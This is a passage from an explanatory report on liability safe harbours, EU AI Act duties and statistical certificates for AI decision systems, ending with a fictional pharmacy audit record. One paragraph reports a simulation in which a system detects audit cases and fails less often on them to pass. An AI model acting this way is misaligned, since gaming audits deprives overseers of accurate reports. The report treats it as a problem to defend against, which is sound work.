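Ohio's House Bill 628 would give certification far more weight. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), written for Ohio's legislature, the Attorney General would license private verification organizations, each for specific risks. To get a licence, an organization would have to define an acceptable level of each risk, with measurable outcome metrics, baselines, targets, data sources and methods of measurement. A bound on the per-case harm rate would fit these requirements well, since it already consists of a metric, a target and a method.

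A verified system would bring a presumption against liability for personal injury or property damage, on three conditions:

- The system was verified at the time of the injury.
- The injury arose from a risk that the organization was licensed to verify, and did verify, for that system.
- The system belonged to the market segment that the licence covered, if the licence named one.

An injured person could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". They would have to prove that the defendant did something on a fixed list and that this was a proximate cause of the injury. The list includes reckless or intentional misconduct, misleading the verifier, breaking a condition of the verification, hiding newly identified risks and ignoring corrective action that the verifier prescribed.

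The list doesn't include ordinary carelessness. If the pharmacy chain had its system verified at a tolerance of 2%, the patient might prove beyond dispute that $60,000 of extra reviews would have saved patients $100,000, and still lose. Her lawyers would have to look for something like a rise in errors that the chain had noticed but not reported.

| Version | Defendants covered | Effect of certification or audit | What the injured person must show |
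|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Anyone | Complete defence | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, after the April 2025 amendments | Developers | Presumption of due care | Evidence contrary to the presumption |
| SB 813, as signed in September 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Relevant, but not conclusive | Negligence in the usual way |
| HB 628, as introduced | Anyone | Presumption against liability | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury |

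The duty to report newly identified risks could reward an operator for not looking for them, because a chain that never checks a sample of accepted requests has nothing to report. The bill partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to demand ongoing monitoring and to revoke the verification of anyone who doesn't comply. How well this worked would depend on how much monitoring each verifier demanded.

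Another provision fits badly with statistical guarantees. The Attorney General would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the licence was meant to prevent, although the verifier might get a chance to fix the problem. But any tolerance above zero allows for some harm. A verifier that certified the chain at 2% would expect up to 2,000 wrong approvals a year, and it could lose its licence after the first severe reaction. A rule based on whether the harm rate had exceeded the certified level would fit the rest of the bill better.

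HB 628 is unlikely to become law soon. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists three hearings in March 2026. The witnesses in favour included the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Fathom, which had also sponsored California's SB 813, and no opponents are listed. A later copy of the page shows the bill still in the Technology and Innovation Committee. Ford (2026), in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*, reported in November that eight AI bills were waiting in that committee and that Ohio was unlikely to pass major AI rules in 2026. Bills that don't pass by the end of the session in December lapse, and sponsors have to reintroduce them.

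Colorado wrote a duty of care into its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law would have presumed that those who followed its detailed rules had taken such care. Only the Attorney General could have enforced it, so it wouldn't have helped a patient who sued a pharmacy. Colorado repealed the duty in May 2026, before it took effect.

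### The case for and against a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects defendants from liability if they meet set conditions. Ohio's HB 628 and the first version of SB 813 propose one for certified AI.

Supporters argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward, because audits are expensive and a company may not pay for one if a court can disregard it. Fathom, which hoped to become one of the certifiers, said SB 813 would align business incentives with safety. The trade association TechNet, which opposed the bill, unintentionally supported the argument when it complained, after the presumption was removed, that the bill "lacks clear incentives". A group of academics and civil society experts also argued that independent bodies could update their standards faster than a government agency.

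Negligence law's treatment of written tolerances adds to this argument. The chain's certificate helps to prove that it foresaw the patient's harm, and its calibration data may show exactly which precaution it should have taken. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the chain not to calibrate. If certification carries some legal benefit, operators have less reason to avoid measuring their errors.

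The argument against a safe harbour is that it removes the reason to do better than the certificate requires. Under ordinary negligence law, the chain can expect to pay for many of the errors that cheap reviews would have prevented. If a 2% certificate protected it from liability, the chain would save $60,000 by skipping the extra reviews, and patients would bear $100,000 in losses. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis makes this argument in general terms. It predicts a "check-the-box" approach in which developers stop looking for new risks once certified, and adds that injured people would have to absorb losses that others caused.

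The committee also warned of a race to the bottom, because certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards. A certifier could weaken a statistical certificate without visible dishonesty by accepting a looser tolerance, easier calibration cases or labels from less careful experts, and the calculation would still be correct. California's final law reduces the risk somewhat by prohibiting recognised auditors from accepting payment that depends on their results, but clients could still choose the most lenient auditor.

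A further, practical objection is that reliable auditors barely exist yet. In a letter about a related bill, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups call the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Those groups were opposing regulation of auditors, but their observation also counts against legal immunity. Immunity would replace the court's judgment with the auditor's before anyone has agreed on how auditors should work.

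The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that a safe harbour is also unnecessary. It said that a company can already tell the court it met a certifier's standards if they are good, and that injured people shouldn't lose their claims because of poor ones.

On balance, the case against a full safe harbour for deferring systems is stronger than the case for one, because a bound on the error rate doesn't show that the tolerated rate was reasonable. Someone has to judge that separately, and an operator or its paid certifier has an interest in finding the rate reasonable. A narrower protection would be easier to defend. A legislature could bar claimants from using the mere existence of a written tolerance as proof of carelessness, but still let them argue that the operator ignored a cheap precaution. That would reduce the legal risk of measuring errors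 without excusing the operator from acting on what it finds.

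## The EU AI Act and proposed certificates: what the record should contain

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them, document the results and monitor the systems after release. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. AI safety components in products such as surgical robots also count as high-risk.

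The Act sets no numerical error rate for any of these systems. Under *Article 15*, they must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 9* also requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A tolerance and a failure allowance would fit that phrase well, but the provider chooses both the metric and the threshold.

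| Article | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The metric and the threshold |
| 11, documentation | Keep a technical file with dated, signed test reports and accuracy figures for particular groups | The kind of statistical evidence |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Whether to record each confidence score |
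| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Whether a person reviews each decision |
| 15, accuracy | Achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy | The level, and which error rate to use |
| 72, monitoring after release | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | The sample size, and the error rate at which to stop |

The provider of the 1,000-case system in the opening example could therefore declare 97% accuracy by counting only accepted cases, although only 95% of final decisions are right.

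Article 14 allows automatic decisions, since it doesn't require a person to review every case. But reviewers who see only deferred cases can't override the accepted ones, so deferral alone probably doesn't satisfy the article. Someone also needs the means to reopen accepted cases and stop the system.

Providers must keep the technical file for ten years but the logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. An injured person may sue long after those six months, and both sides may then need the confidence score to argue about causation. Operators therefore have a reason to keep scores longer than the Act requires, as far as privacy law allows.

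### When the duties apply

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

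Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't apply yet, so in practice Article 72 will take effect when those rules do. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

Systems already on the market when the rules start, and new copies of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives other providers a reason to keep selling an old model, even when a new one would make fewer errors.

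Harmonised standards, which are technical standards officially recognised by the EU, could eventually specify how to measure error rates. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by the time of the update, with the rest still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers a company's quality management and leaves the measurement of accuracy to later standards. A provider that calibrates a system today therefore has no official method to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards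 for AI* (2026), published in November, concerns how openly these standards are being developed.

### An authority that sets the failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certificate. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera lens. The developer then uses a statistical tool to verify that the system's failure probability is below the limit. The proposal follows the example of aviation, where the failure probability of a critical function such as flight control must not exceed one in a billion per hour.

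The first stage would fill a gap, because a provider that picks its own threshold benefits from a loose one, whereas an authority would have to defend its number in public. Levy and Perl admit that many AI uses have no accident record and no agreement about acceptable failure rates. The authority would have to create that agreement, which took decades in aviation.

The second stage uses a tool called RoMA, which makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records, for each copy, the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rescales them if they don't. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often an altered copy would produce a wrong answer. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs.

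The method is not distribution-free, because its calculation is valid only if the scores follow the curve. Suppose that, in 1,000 altered copies of a photograph, the highest wrong-answer confidence averages 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model fails when this confidence passes 50%. That threshold is eight standard deviations above the average, so the curve predicts less than one failure in a thousand trillion copies. If one copy in 2,000 has glare at an angle that makes the model fail, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing no such copy, and the scores can then pass the normality test. The true failure rate would be hundreds of billions of times higher than the predicted one. The exact binomial bound for 1,000 copies without a failure is about 0.3%, which is much weaker but correct, since the true rate is 0.05%.

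Levy and Perl acknowledge the assumption and leave distribution-free methods to future work. They report that language models' scores often fail the normality test when the altered copies contain typing errors, and they suggest narrowing the range of changes in that case until the scores look normal. A developer who does this chooses the certificate's scope after seeing results, much like an operator who picks a threshold because it happened to pass.

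In one comparison with exhaustive testing, RoMA's estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, even though the scores weren't normally distributed. That is good accuracy when the failure rate is about 6%, but if the limit is one in a billion, an error of even 0.1 percentage points is a million times the limit.

The averaging step is also difficult because gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 billion billion images. Even the exact binomial bound would require 4.6 billion cases without a failure. Levy and Perl use an automatic braking system with this limit as their example, but they describe only the procedure and give no measured failure rate.

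gRoMA also starts only from inputs that the model classifies correctly. Ordinary mistakes on unaltered cases don't count, and these are what a deferring system needs to bound. An authority could still keep the first stage and require an exact bound on labelled cases for the second, as long as its limit were nearer to 1% than to one in a billion.

### A claim with an expiry date

The proposal by deVadoss already uses the exact binomial bound. He defines a claim about one deployment with these parts:

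- Configuration: a digital fingerprint of the exact model version, prompts, tools and resource limits.
- Mix of cases: the share of each kind of case that the operator expects.
- Threshold and confidence: the highest failure rate allowed, and the failure allowance for the audit.
- Monitoring and expiry: the confidence level of later checks, and the number of cases after which the claim lapses.
- Fallback: who or what takes over when the claim ends.

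The operator must withdraw the claim when it expires, a monitoring alarm sounds or the configuration changes. At the 5% failure threshold, with a 2.5% allowance for wrongly passing a system, an audit of 400 cases can include at most 11 failures. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time would have 11 or fewer failures in 1.9% of audits, but 12 or fewer in 3.6%, which is above the allowance.

An operator can make an audit easier to pass by declaring a favourable mix of cases. Suppose a system fails on 1% of simple cases and 15% of complex ones, and 30% of its cases are complex. Its overall failure rate is 5.2%. If the operator declares that only 10% are complex and the auditor samples accordingly, the rate in the audit is 2.4%. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments in which operators could do this. Among those with a true failure rate above 5%, the chance of certification rose from 0.2% to 46%.

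His remedy is a fine that grows with the squared difference between the declared and actual shares. A large enough fine brought false certification back to about 0.2%, although some operators still misreported their shares slightly. This works only if someone other than the operator, such as the cloud company hosting the system, sees the actual cases.

A system might also fail less often when it detects an audit. In another simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% detected every audit case and failed 60% less often on those, so it passed the audit 74% of the time. To prevent this, the auditor can secretly choose which real cases to check and publish an encrypted commitment to that choice beforehand. The chance of passing then falls to 0.2%. The same precaution would help with human reviewers, who may also take more care when they know someone is checking.

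deVadoss argues that expiry should act as a standard of care. Under the US rule of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can establish carelessness without a separate inquiry into what was reasonable. If a regulation required operators to file an expiry date, running the system past that date would breach a legal duty. He compares this to an airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

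The argument depends on a regulation that doesn't yet exist. Where certification is voluntary, as under California's SB 813, running a system past a self-imposed date would only be evidence of carelessness. An operator could also avoid the problem by choosing a distant date. The right date depends on how quickly the cases change, which can't be calculated from the binomial bound, so a regulator would probably have to set a maximum period.

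He also contrasts his claim with the AI Act, saying that its conformity assessments don't expire, which is only partly true. Certificates from outside assessors last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. But providers of most of the listed uses assess their own systems, and their declarations have no end date.

Withdrawing a system also adds work. In a simulation where the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, switching to the fallback after an alarm cut failures from about 220 to 41. As with human review, there was a break-even cost. Because the fallback failed 1% of the time, switching did more harm than good if the extra work per case cost more than 0.19 times the harm of a failure. A regulator that counts only incidents would miss this, so the operator should also report how many cases the fallback handled and how much the extra work cost.

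### Certifying again after each change

If every change to the system invalidates the claim, an operator will need many certifications. The breast-screening system in the PRAIM study changed its AI models three times in under two years. Each new audit is also another chance for a bad version to pass by luck.

deVadoss compares three ways of handling this over 24 certifications, each with 400 audited cases and a 5% threshold. The system's true failure rate was 2% in about 70% of the audits. In the rest it was exactly 5%, which counts as unacceptable. The starting allowance was 5%.

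| Failure allowance | Acceptable versions certified | Runs with at least one false certificate | False share of certificates (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved at each certification | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% every time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving the allowance with each audit gives the first 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. But the audits soon become very hard to pass. The first allows 11 failures, the fifth 7, the tenth 4 and the fifteenth 2. A version with a true failure rate of 2% has an 89% chance of passing the first audit and a 10% chance of passing the tenth.

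Much of this problem comes from keeping the audit at 400 cases. To have an 80% chance of passing, such a version needs 312 cases at the first certification and about 890 at the tenth. An operator who can run audits of that size can keep the stronger guarantee.

With alpha-investing, the operator starts with an error budget, uses part of it on each audit and regains some after each pass. The method limits the share of certificates that are false, roughly speaking, and lets an operator with good versions continue indefinitely. In this simulation it did slightly worse on every measure in the table than repeating the 5% test. It does better when most versions are bad. If all 24 versions had a true failure rate of 5%, every certificate would be false, and repeating the test would produce 0.85 of them on average. Alpha-investing would keep that average at or below 0.05.

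A regulator can't know beforehand which kind of operator it is dealing with, so some correction is necessary. An assessor also has to know how many previous audits the system has had, including those it failed.

### Guarantees for each group

An overall audit can miss that a system fails on 15% of the cases in a small group when it fails on only 2% of the rest. deVadoss varied the sizes of the group and the audit, again with a threshold of 5%.

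| Group's share of cases | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing with 400 cases | Chance of passing with 1,600 cases | Random cases needed to certify an acceptable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 85% | 100% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 63% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 33% | 91% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 4% | 9% | 1,560 |

A larger audit confirms more reliably that the overall rate is below 5%, which makes the smaller groups' problem less likely to be noticed. An audit of 400 cases contains only about four from a group that makes up 1% of the total.

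The last column assumes that the auditor samples at random from all cases until about 312 come from the group. If the operator can identify the group's members before labeling, experts need to label only those 312. For a group that makes up 1% of cases, the operator still has to receive about 31,200 cases to find them, and a small hospital may not see that many in a year.

To cover several groups, the auditor samples each one separately and divides the failure allowance among them. With five groups, each gets an allowance of 0.5%, and the number of labelled cases needed per group rises only from 312 to 450, for a total of 2,250. The operator can also set a different threshold for each group, so that one difficult group does not cause cases from every group to be deferred. Groupwise conformal risk control, the 2026 method for medical image segmentation, gives only an average guarantee.

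The operator must name the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could draw their boundaries so that each one passes.

Some groups are defined by sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The 2026 amendments to the Act let providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An assessor may therefore be unable to repeat the group analysis later, so the record should contain the counts for each group.

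### A specimen record

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the previous section operated in the EU and recalibrated its system after the patient's injury. The record below is fictional. As in Yu and Liu, each set of labels has one purpose, and "cannot certify" is a valid result. As in Chatrath and colleagues, the final decisions are tested on a second set of cases with the threshold fixed. The exact upper bounds are rounded up.

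| Field | Entry | Question an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Renewal requests from adults who take fewer than ten regular medicines, about 90,000 a year | Does the claim cover this patient? |
| Rate | Wrong approvals divided by automatic approvals, with a tolerance of 2% | Which error rate is this? |
| Result | 1,500 requests, 1,050 automatic approvals, 10 wrong. Upper bound 1.8%, failure allowance 2.5% | Can I repeat the calculation? |
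| Reason for the tolerance | The next stricter threshold would cost €36,000 a year for 9,000 more reviews and prevent at most about 180 errors, worth €18,000 | Why is this rate acceptable? |
| Labels | Two senior pharmacists who didn't see the machine's answer. A third settled 61 disagreements | Whose judgement counts as right? |
| Sampling | Random draw from all branches, March to August 2026, one request per patient, no exclusions | Do these cases resemble future ones, and are they independent? |
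| Mix of cases | Heart and blood pressure 55%, diabetes 20%, other 25% | Has the mix changed since? |
| Thresholds tried | 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 passed in that order. 0.93 failed, with 16 wrong in 1,170 approvals | How many chances did the operator have? |
| Earlier certifications | None. This one uses 5% of a total allowance of 10%, and the next may use 2.5% | Did earlier versions fail? |
| Versions | Model 4.2, rule file 17, threshold 0.95. Weekly updates to the drug list are allowed | Is this the system that made the decision? |
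| Groups | Ten or more medicines: pharmacists decide everything, because only 140 labelled cases exist and a 0.5% tolerance needs at least 736. Under 18: pharmacists decide everything. Over 75: 3 wrong in 210 approvals, no separate guarantee | Who might face a higher risk? |
| Human performance | In 1,000 new requests, the machine got 7 of 702 wrong and 14 pharmacists got 15 of 298 wrong. Upper bound on all final errors 3.4%, failure allowance 2.5%. Pharmacists working alone: not measured | How accurate are the final decisions? |
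| Monitoring | Pharmacists label 1,000 random approvals each quarter. Automation stops if more than 12 are wrong | Would the operator notice a rise in errors? |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, 80,000 automatic approvals, a failed quarterly check or any unlisted change, whichever comes first | Was the claim still valid on that date? |
| Fallback | Pharmacists decide every request, about 1,200 more a week. Temporary staff can start within two days | Could the operator really stop? |

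The two bounds each use a failure allowance of 2.5%, so both hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. The figure for patients over 75 has no share of the allowance, so the chain should not present it as a guarantee.

The entry on versions departs from deVadoss's proposal, which treats any configuration change as a new system. Applied strictly, that rule would end the certificate every week when the drug list changes. Allowing the updates is practical, but the original bound doesn't cover their effects, so the chain has to rely on its quarterly checks to detect any harm they cause.

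Those checks will sometimes stop a system that hasn't got worse. If the true error rate stays at the observed 0.95%, about one in six quarterly checks will find more than 12 errors in 1,000 approvals. Checking 1,500 approvals and allowing 20 errors would reduce this to about one in eighteen, but would mean labelling 2,000 more approvals a year.

The chain can't use this record to claim that patients are safer than they were with pharmacists alone, because it never measured how well pharmacists do on the requests the machine now approves. If the chain notes this gap in the record, an assessor can at least see which study is missing.

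An assessor can recalculate the bounds in a minute but can't tell from the record whether the chain fixed the order of thresholds before seeing the labels. The chain can prove this by depositing a timestamped fingerprint of its test plan with a third party before labelling begins. The quality of the labels is harder to verify. The assessor would have to draw a random sample of the 1,500 requests, including approvals the chain counted as correct, and ask other pharmacists to judge them again.
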